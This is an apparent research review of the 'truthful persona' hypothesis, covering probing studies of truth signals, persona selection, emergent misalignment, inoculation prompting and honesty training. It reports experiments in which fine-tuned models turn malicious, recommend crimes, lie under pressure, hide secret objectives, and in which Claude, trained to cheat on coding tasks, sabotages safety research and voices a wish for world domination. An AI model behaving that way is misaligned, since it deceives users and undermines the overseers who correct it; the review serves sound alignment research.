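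Repetition may outweigh a source's good reputation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. Krestnikov found that small models preferred a consistent false rule once it was in the majority, although those texts contained nothing from which the models could learn a source's reputation. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition within a prompt could reverse a model's preference for more credible sources.

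The best evidence that a source's general record can outweigh direct evidence about a particular alias comes from a variation on the tag experiment in which the tags were right only part of the time. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had also trained on questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. This is also a risk, since a model can absorb the mistakes of a source that is usually right.

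In the biographies, each person whose details were disputed had one version from each side, so that experiment can't show how often sources with poor records must repeat a claim before a model believes them over a source with a good record. Researchers could test this by training a model on one statement from a source with a good record and 2, 10 or 50 statements that contradict it from sources with poor records. To imitate a popular myth, the contradicting statements would all have to give the same wrong answer.

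## Whether the learned feature tracks truth, plausibility or a character's beliefs

A model that learns to recognise reliable sources may do so by a feature that usually goes with truth but isn't truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* concedes that the feature its experiments point to could be spurious. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting any of the following:

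- whether the statement is true
- whether it sounds true, in that it resembles the true statements people usually write
- whether the current speaker, real or invented, would believe it

Truth, plausibility and a character's beliefs agree on most statements, so researchers need statements on which they differ to tell which one the feature tracks. "Frogs are reptiles" is false but sounds true to many people, while "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" is true but sounds false. Charles Darwin, who died in 1882, would probably have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether and rejected the idea that continents drift.

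If the learned feature tracks plausibility, a truthful persona built on it would favour popular myths, which sound true, instead of guarding against them. If the feature tracks the speaker's beliefs, a persona changes what the model represents as true as well as what it says, so a probe applied to a model playing a conspiracy theorist would score the theorist's claims as true.

### What sounds true

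*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026) tests whether base models track truth or plausibility. The researchers used released checkpoints (copies saved during training) from two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. They gave each checkpoint a list of obviously true and obviously false statements with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The labels match both what is true and what sounds true, so a model could follow either rule. The researchers then compared the probabilities each checkpoint gave to "True" and "False" for 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions.

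During pretraining, models alternate between following truth and following plausibility from one checkpoint to another, so later checkpoints don't consistently do better than earlier ones. The researchers call this mode-hopping and found it throughout their set of tests. In one arithmetic test, the answers to the examples happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of the new problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion because it continued the sequence instead, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

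Ordinary noise is unlikely to have caused the swings. The same checkpoints had stable scores on ten standard datasets, and one more training step barely changed their answers. Averaging the parameters of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings on the sequence tests but did not remove them. The researchers conjecture that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that the latest training data determines which one the model uses. This has some support, since they could stabilise the arithmetic result in either direction by choosing the data.

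A model is unlikely to forget hundreds of facts and relearn them in such a short stretch of training. More likely, it has both signals throughout, and training changes which one a prompt brings out. This complicates the persona hypothesis, because if obviously reliable text can bring out either "true" or "sounds true", a model's answers about myths may depend on when its developers stopped training.

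The test may not distinguish a model that follows plausibility from one that repeats the previous answers. In the paper's sample prompts for each set, both examples before a surprising truth are false, and both examples before a misconception are true. If the full prompts followed this pattern, the two models would fail in the same way, and another of the paper's tests shows that models do repeat answers. A different sample has a true statement before a surprising truth, so the labels may be mixed. Balancing the labels in every prompt would rule out repetition as an explanation.

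In a persona test from the same set, the researchers gave models about 90 to 100 harmless biographical facts about a historical figure, written as first-person answers, then asked further questions. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B recognised Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required it to use the identity, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five questions per figure, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a model can apparently infer who is speaking without answering as that speaker would, and the persona hypothesis requires it to do both.

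Probe performance also depends on how a statement is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and in French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to each version, so a failure could not be due to testing a probe on a kind of text it had not been fitted to. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the rewritten text became less like pretraining text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to it. This happened on all four datasets, including TruthfulQA, and even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in the usual format.

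They conclude that the truth signal relies on superficial resemblance to the training data. A milder reading is that a model must work out which fact a sentence is about before judging it, and garbled text makes that harder, as it would for a person. The persona hypothesis suggests a third explanation, that typos make the writer look unreliable, but this fits the result badly. An unreliable writer should lower the scores of true and false statements alike, and a newly fitted probe could adjust to that, but the probes lost the difference between true and false statements.

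Plausibility also affects which falsehoods a model can learn to treat as true. For 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability predicted how fully the model adopted the claim after training on documents that asserted it, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most of their measures.

### What the speaker believes

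Burns and colleagues' requirement that a probe give confident and opposite outputs for a statement and its negation seemed to pick out what a model represents as true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement isn't specific to truth. For each question, the method minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

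where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the question followed by each answer. Take any feature h of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h must be. A banana detector thus satisfies the requirement perfectly.

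The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the method finds them. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of film reviews and added to each a statement, chosen at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The method found the reviews' actual sentiment when these statements were absent, but found Alice's opinion when they were included. The sentiment was still visible in the activations, as a smaller division within each of the two groups created by Alice's opinion.

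The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made Alice's opinion a very good predictor of the next word. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can represent both the right answer and a character's answer, and that the character's answer can be more prominent. It also weakens the evidence from Burns and colleagues. Their probes may have found whichever feature was most prominent, which usually agreed with the truth in their datasets.

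Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, asked whether a model still represents the right answer internally when it answers as a character who is wrong. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, making 96 "quirky" models. Each gives right answers when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

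The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, and then applied them to Bob's, where the two can differ. A probe that had learned to predict the output would switch to Bob's errors. In the middle layers, most probes kept tracking the right answer. Mallen and colleagues express this as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

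The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the lower score of a probe fitted to Bob's answers and the higher score of one fitted to the right answers in Alice's prompts. It recovered 75% when the researchers fitted the probe on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In later layers, some probes matched Bob's answers instead of the right ones.

These models seem to work out the right answer first and then adapt it to the character. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic model, whose activations contained both the true and the false answer. But the design of the quirky models favours this result. Fine-tuning taught each model both Alice's and Bob's answers to the same task, and the model needs the right answer to reproduce some of Bob's errors. For example, it can't tell that the first digit of a sum is one too high without adding the numbers. A model imitating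 someone who sincerely believes a myth doesn't need to work out the truth.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used characters with real, well-documented beliefs: ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. They wrote 120 false statements that each would have believed and matched them with 120 on similar topics that each would have rejected. For Darwin, their example of the first kind is that the aether exists, and their example of the second is that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both are false, so a probe that tracked only truth would treat them alike.

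They put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, which never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, in which the model first learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains on the character's reflections about itself

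For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

A linear probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers also tested the model's behaviour by having it assert a false claim and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

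| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses different statements. The rise of 0.28 is for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and the percentages beside it cover a wider range of claims.

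Prompts and examples also changed the probe's scores very little, although the model identified itself as the character every time under a system prompt. False claims that the character would believe did move slightly towards "true" relative to matched claims that the character would reject, and this held for all 15 characters under both system prompts and fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned Darwin is an example of a shallow persona. It asserted that the aether carries light, but when challenged it abandoned that belief while staying in character, replying in a convincing Victorian manner that the subject was beyond its competence. About claims from their era that are still considered true, fine-tuned characters held their position 65% of the time.

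Ordinary role-play therefore mostly changes the model's output. Alpaca's truthful fine-tuning resembled the in-character fine-tuning here, since both used LoRA on a few hundred questions and answers. It may have been equally shallow, changing Alpaca's answers but not what it represented as true, which would be consistent with the persona hypothesis. Character training seems to go deeper. It also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and it lowered those truths' scores on newly fitted probes but not on the original probe.

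The probes are a weak point. After in-character fine-tuning, false claims that the character would believe had an average score of 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 with no character involved, more than a third of the way from false to true. Claims like the one about the aether are false but plausible, so the probe may be responding partly to plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it may track coherence or likelihood. A claim's probe score also only weakly predicted whether a character would defend it, with a correlation of 0.21.

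### When a conversation reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The first direction they found tracked the answer the prompt called for. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two wrong answers as examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both.

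They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written any of it. Even with the more robust direction, the signal reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct before the conversation | Correct after it |
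|---|---|---|
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |
| The model's own identity | 90% | 63% |
| General science | 99% | 95% |

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal switched whenever the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly affected the signal. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge probably hasn't changed.

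The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Lampinen and colleagues measured at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where a role should matter most. Sturgeon and colleagues measured at the end of a full statement by the user, although they got similar results when they moved the statement to the model's turn. The questions about chakras also concerned what the model had just been discussing. A system prompt to play Darwin is openly a request to pretend, so it may work more like the science fiction story than like a long conversation in which the model has already committed itself. Applying both measurements to the same conversations would show which difference matters.

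The chakra result causes two problems for the persona hypothesis. First, if the signal can reverse for the topic under discussion, a probe may score a false answer as true precisely when a persona has caused the model's error. Second, the reversal is narrower than the hypothesis predicts. A writer who claims to be a god is clearly an unreliable source and should therefore be wrong about other subjects too, yet accuracy on general science fell by only four points. Gemma is a post-trained model, so its Assistant persona may have limited the drop, and a base model would be a fairer test.

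### One truth signal or several

Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis requires a signal that works across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested for one in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes fitted to one kind worked well on the others, so "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" share something in the activations. Because Frodo never existed, the common signal can't be a record of literal truth, and might be closer to whether a statement is the right thing to say in its context.

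The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed expertise had stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Here "true" means consistent with the model's earlier answer, which may have been wrong, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe for factual truth to succeed.

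For the other kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then met the user's expectations, and the researchers counted true ones as lies. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only what the user expects would score close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they do neither consistently. A probe trained on this inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. This is far below chance, so the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones, as it would if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

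A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each of them. The researchers take this to mean that a general truth direction exists alongside the narrower ones, and that probes fitted to one dataset fail to find it. But a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe fitted to every dataset could combine several narrow signals into one that looks general. A more convincing test would be to fit the probe without the sycophancy and inverted lying datasets, then test it on them.

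They also report that one measure of the similarity between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will work on another dataset (R² = 0.98). For probes with weights a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. One of the two probes was fitted to the same kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, so any probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The result is a useful check but doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a signal.

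Post-training seems to weaken the connection between the signals for factual truth and for sticking to one's answer. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes fitted to four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the post-trained versions, it was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, though the comparison can't show which change causes the other. The base models matter more for a hypothesis about pretraining, and the closer connection in them gives it some support.

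Steering gave less encouraging results. The researchers steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer). Directions specific to one subject raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, because a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only about 1.05. The general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, which may have made it track factual truth poorly. Still, a truthful persona has to control what a model says on every subject, and the general direction did not improve the answers, although it worked as a probe on every subject.

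*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026) tries to use the persona hypothesis to build better probes. The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the model's default character was close to the honest group.

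They then described each new text by its positions along the first three directions and fitted deception probes to those three numbers. On most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes fitted to the full activations, and the improvement was largest where the ordinary probes had transferred worst. Some of the new probes did worse on new examples from their own dataset. A similar set of characters gave similar results for sycophancy, and the findings broadly held in an 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain may come from using only three numbers, which makes a probe less likely to fit the quirks of a small dataset.

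This is evidence that differences between characters are a useful way to organise a model's activations. But the evidence concerns honesty, and an honest speaker can be wrong. A direction that separates spin doctors from fact checkers might classify an InfoWars writer who sincerely believes that vaccines cause cancer as honest. To test for a truthful persona, researchers would need to contrast sincere characters who are usually right with sincere characters who are usually wrong.

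### Why probes and outputs disagree

Much of the case for a hidden truth signal rests on probes that are more accurate than the model's own answers. The persona hypothesis has a ready explanation, which is that the model represents the truth while an untruthful persona controls the output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, and distinguished three situations:

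- The output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure. They call this confabulation.
- The probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. They call this "deception", in quotation marks, because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
- The probe is better on some questions and the output on others. They call this heterogeneity.

Only "deception" is what one would expect if a persona were overriding a clear truth signal. It was rare on two of the three datasets, which contained general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and science exam questions (SciQ). It was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. The accuracies for GPT-J suggest why:

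| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On CREAK, the model's output was no more accurate than chance. The prompt probably failed to get the model to do the task, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt likely exists. On SciQ, combining the output with the probe was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than using the probe alone, so the output must have contained information that the probe missed.

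The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had been given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. The probe's main advantage was calibration, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. A gap between probe and output is therefore not enough to show that a model represents the truth but outputs something else.

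None of the three datasets targets popular myths, where the persona hypothesis most clearly predicts such a gap. Researchers could repeat the analysis on a current base model with two sets of questions, one about myths and one about equally difficult facts that have no popular wrong answer. If untruthful personas override a truth signal, cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong should be concentrated among the myths. A prompt that selects a reliable source should then eliminate many of these cases.

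## What the hypothesis predicts for training assistants to be truthful

Developers can't check an assistant's answers on every subject, so they depend on training in some areas to improve its answers in others. If the truthful persona hypothesis is right, a little training on true answers should make the assistant more truthful on many unrelated subjects, and a little training on false answers should make it less truthful on just as many. Neither kind of training should teach it facts about those subjects that its pretraining text didn't state.

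How much further training helps or harms depends on how truthful the model already is. In the earlier invented example, an assistant with a weight of 95% on the truthful persona gives the true answer with a probability of 87%. Further training equivalent to three true statements would raise this to 90%, while the equivalent of three false ones would lower it to 23%. If an assistant is already fairly truthful, the harm from training on false statements should therefore be much easier to see than the benefit from training on true ones. Alpaca had more to gain because it initially answered most TruthfulQA questions falsely.

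Training can still improve how a model handles questions it can't answer. A persona can't supply a missing fact, but it might determine whether the model invents one or answers that it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) supports this distinction. It argues that fine-tuning a model for a specialised field impairs its ability to express the limits of its knowledge but leaves its internal record of those limits intact. The researchers restored this ability by returning selected neurons to their earlier values, with little effect on the specialised task.

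### Accuracy and honesty

An assistant is accurate if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it internally represents as true. A sincere InfoWars writer who makes false claims is therefore honest but inaccurate. Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis is about accuracy, while most later research on training assistants is about honesty, so results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

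*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty separately by putting models under pressure to lie. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which also uses the test, describes the score as a check on whether a model's answer under pressure matches its belief under a normal prompt. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest. Most leading models did well on truthfulness benchmarks but often lied under pressure. A developer could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more honest. Honesty training can likewise leave a model untruthful, because a model can honestly repeat a myth it learned as fact.

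### The persona selection model

In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues apply reasoning like that of Joshi's group to the Assistant persona. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the model on a reply to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt.

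In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule again, with h standing for a hypothesis about the character:

p(h | training) ∝ p(h) · p(y₁ | x₁, h) · p(y₂ | x₂, h) · …

Each reply used in fine-tuning raises the weight on characters who would probably have given it and lowers the weight on the rest. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning probably has other effects too.

The main change from the original hypothesis is that a reply can be evidence of any trait, including motives. This can affect accuracy even when none of the training data is false. In one example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to give the number of US states as 38. The old names aren't false, but the people who used them mostly lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states for a time. A character from that period would sincerely give an answer that is now wrong.

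A model can also learn how a character behaves from text that describes the character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also cite work from 2026 in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems to pretraining text. The resulting assistant behaved worse with more descriptions of bad behaviour and better with more descriptions of good behaviour. By the same reasoning, the many articles about chatbots inventing facts might make an assistant more likely to invent them.

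### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

Marks and colleagues consider a case that developers face, in which a company gives an assistant a system prompt and tells it to keep the contents secret. When a user asks what the system prompt is, the assistant could claim not to know, or it could reply that it can't say. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie because the system prompt is in the model's context. The persona selection model predicts that training on that reply will make the Assistant more willing to lie in other situations.

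Suppose, for illustration, that an honest character in this position would claim ignorance 2% of the time, and a character willing to lie would do so 50% of the time. Each training example in which the assistant claims ignorance then divides the odds on the honest character by 25. If the honest character starts with a weight of 95%, a single example reduces it to 43%. Real training moves a model much less per example, but developers use thousands of examples. Training on the reply "I can't say" would not lower the odds in this way, because honest people keep confidences too.

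This is a prediction, and a model could fit the training data without learning to lie. In an appendix, Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who is informed up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who truthfully doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The two solutions should generalize differently, because a lying Alice might deceive users about anything, while a switch to Bob might make the model ignorant of other recent events.

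### What spreads from wrong answers

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is the strongest evidence that narrow training can change an assistant's whole character. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security vulnerability. On unrelated prompts, the model then expressed malicious views, such as a wish to harm people.

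Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to wrong advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested each copy on 44 prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

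Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, and training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as its first three suggestions. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which included advice as extreme as never seeing a doctor.

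A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the standard one. Misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own replies and receives only a score for each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. Some of these models referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona", in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

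These experiments confirm that training on false answers can affect a model's behavior widely, but the effect they found was malice. Most of the 44 prompts are requests for advice or opinions, so they can't show whether a model trained on wrong medical answers also became less accurate about history. Ten of the prompts concern health, so part of the test was close to the training data for the models trained on wrong health advice.

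The result also fits the original hypothesis less well than it first appears. Popular myths come from people who believe them, and believing a myth gives no one a reason to recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues' wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, and Marks and colleagues think that training on such answers suggests a malicious or sarcastic character. If they are right, fine-tuning on popular myths, as Joshi's group did with Alpaca, should lower accuracy but cause much less malice. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on myths and another on equally false answers that nobody believes, then measuring accuracy and malice in both.

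### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

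From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen on the 44 prompts, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which Marks and colleagues note is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activity alone distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others.

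Wang and colleagues came close to the kind of evidence that the truthful persona hypothesis needs. They found a feature in pretraining text, showed that fine-tuning on wrong answers increases it, and changed the model's behaviour by changing the feature. No one has done all three for a feature that separates reliable from unreliable sources. Wang and colleagues would have missed such a feature because they chose features for their effect on malice.

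Research on persona vectors is more directly relevant to factual accuracy. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that directions in a model's activations encode traits such as evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation can move a model along the same vectors, as one would expect if prompting and fine-tuning select from the same set of characters.

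*Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the hallucination persona as a model that fabricates facts to seem more knowledgeable or authoritative when it is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis excludes fabrications, but the vector for this persona suggests that personas affect them too, by influencing whether a model guesses. Steering away from this persona could reduce false statements without adding any knowledge, but it might have no effect on myths, which a model can repeat with complete confidence.

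### Could the account explain anything?

A sceptic could object that the persona selection model would have explained the opposite result equally well. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so insecure code might be better evidence of incompetence than of malice. If Betley's models had remained friendly, a supporter could have given this as the explanation.

The consistency of the training examples is part of the answer. Suppose there is one malicious programmer for every 10,000 careless ones, and that a careless programmer leaves a vulnerability in one task out of five and a malicious one leaves one every time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by five, so after six examples malice is the more likely explanation. Betley's data contained 6,000 insecure examples. But the calculation fails if many programmers know so little about security that they also leave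 a vulnerability every time.

The hypothesis also predicts more bad behavior than we see. After 6,000 such examples, the weight on malice should be almost 100%, yet misaligned models behave badly only some of the time. The finding about subtle errors is also hard to explain. A subtle error looks more like an honest mistake than telling someone never to see a doctor, so it should be weaker evidence of malice. Perhaps a technical answer with a hidden flaw looks like deliberate deception, and a ridiculous answer looks like a joke. Wang and colleagues did find that models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd replies, which they graded as incoherent. But this kind of explanation could fit either result, so it should count for little until someone uses it to predict a new one.

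### Why asking for bad output limits its spread

Inoculation prompting is a better test because it changes what a reply implies about the character, but not the reply itself. Researchers take training examples that would cause emergent misalignment and add a request for the bad behaviour to each prompt. Training on insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the user explicitly asks for insecure code.

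In terms of Bayes' rule, a training example changes the log odds on a malicious character by

log [p(y | x, malicious) / p(y | x, helpful)]

Suppose a malicious character would insert a vulnerability without being asked half the time, and a helpful one 1% of the time. The malicious character is 50 times as likely to give this reply, so the reply is strong evidence of malice. If the user asks for a vulnerability as a teaching example, both characters might supply it 90% of the time. The reply is then equally likely from either, so it doesn't change the odds that the character is malicious. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

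Anthropic found the same pattern in its Claude models. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These wider effects disappeared when the training prompts asked it to cheat. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, training that led to cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but caused no broad misalignment.

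A developer who needs a model to write convincing falsehoods, for fiction or for testing a fact-checker, could use the same method but request falsehoods in the prompts. The earlier results on false documents suggest that the form of the request matters. Instructions to pretend kept Llama from absorbing false claims in conversations, while warning labels on documents mostly failed to prevent this.

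A less reassuring possible explanation of why inoculation works is that the model learns to behave badly only when the request is present. Anyone who wrote a similar prompt could then still elicit the bad behaviour, and ordinary tests would not reveal it.

### Does honesty training carry over?

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers tested ways of making dishonest models honest. According to a summary of the work, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, they used five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on generic examples of honesty raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 65%. Because the examples were generic, this looks like the broad generalization that the hypothesis predicts.

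*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) shows why such gains need a control. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba that give false or evasive answers on politically sensitive topics. Some of the training data consisted of dialogues in which an assistant behaves dishonestly, then admits it when the user asks whether it was honest. As a control, they used the Alpaca dataset, an ordinary set of instructions and replies unrelated to honesty, and it also produced high honesty scores.

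When the researchers used a version of Alpaca with replies from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the scores stayed close to the baseline. They suggest that the original datasets may have given the Qwen models non-Chinese values. This could still be persona selection, since those datasets may have moved the models towards a different kind of writer. But that writer might be less inclined to censor these topics without being more honest in general.

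*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports broader generalization. The researchers used 770 examples to train models to admit their own factual errors, and the models then became much more likely to admit to hidden objectives that a system prompt had given them and told them to keep secret. Admitting a factual error and revealing a secret goal have little in common besides honesty about one's own conduct, so a shared trait is a natural explanation, though a habit of confessing when questioned would also fit. Either way, the training teaches a model to admit an error after making it, which does not by itself prevent the error. The researchers also warn that a model might be unable to describe an objective it acquired through training rather than from a prompt.

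### When false training does not spread

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, found that the effects of training on falsehoods spread almost not at all. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and asked it to reason about each writer's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on its correct transcripts and another on its incorrect ones. In a second version, they made both training sets from the 284 correct transcripts, but reversed the final answers in one set and left the reasoning unchanged.

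They then tested the models on 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. All four copies repeated the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether they had trained on true or false answers. The same happened with Gemma 3 27B. Without the copies trained on true answers, the change would have looked like an effect of training on false answers. Together with the Alpaca result, this suggests that almost any further training can weaken a model's censorship.

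These results don't count heavily against the persona selection model. Honest people often guess an author's gender wrongly, so a wrong guess is weak evidence of a dishonest character, and training on such guesses should cause little dishonesty on other tasks. Africa and Pfau therefore tried to produce something closer to a lie. They selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender, and in 74% of these cases a linear probe could recover the right answer from the model's activations before it began to reason. Training on these arguments made the model repeat the government's framing more often but had no effect on MASK. The effect on other tasks was therefore weak, though 34 examples is a small training set.

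Another of their experiments resembles the "I don't know" case. A model inferred from a question about an algebra exam that the user was a teenager, but left this out of its reply. The researchers trained on replies that hid or revealed such inferences and found no significant difference. This result is also compatible with the persona selection model, since a tactful person might well keep such a guess private. Training an assistant to flatly deny that it has a system prompt would test the prediction more directly, because that would be a clearer lie.

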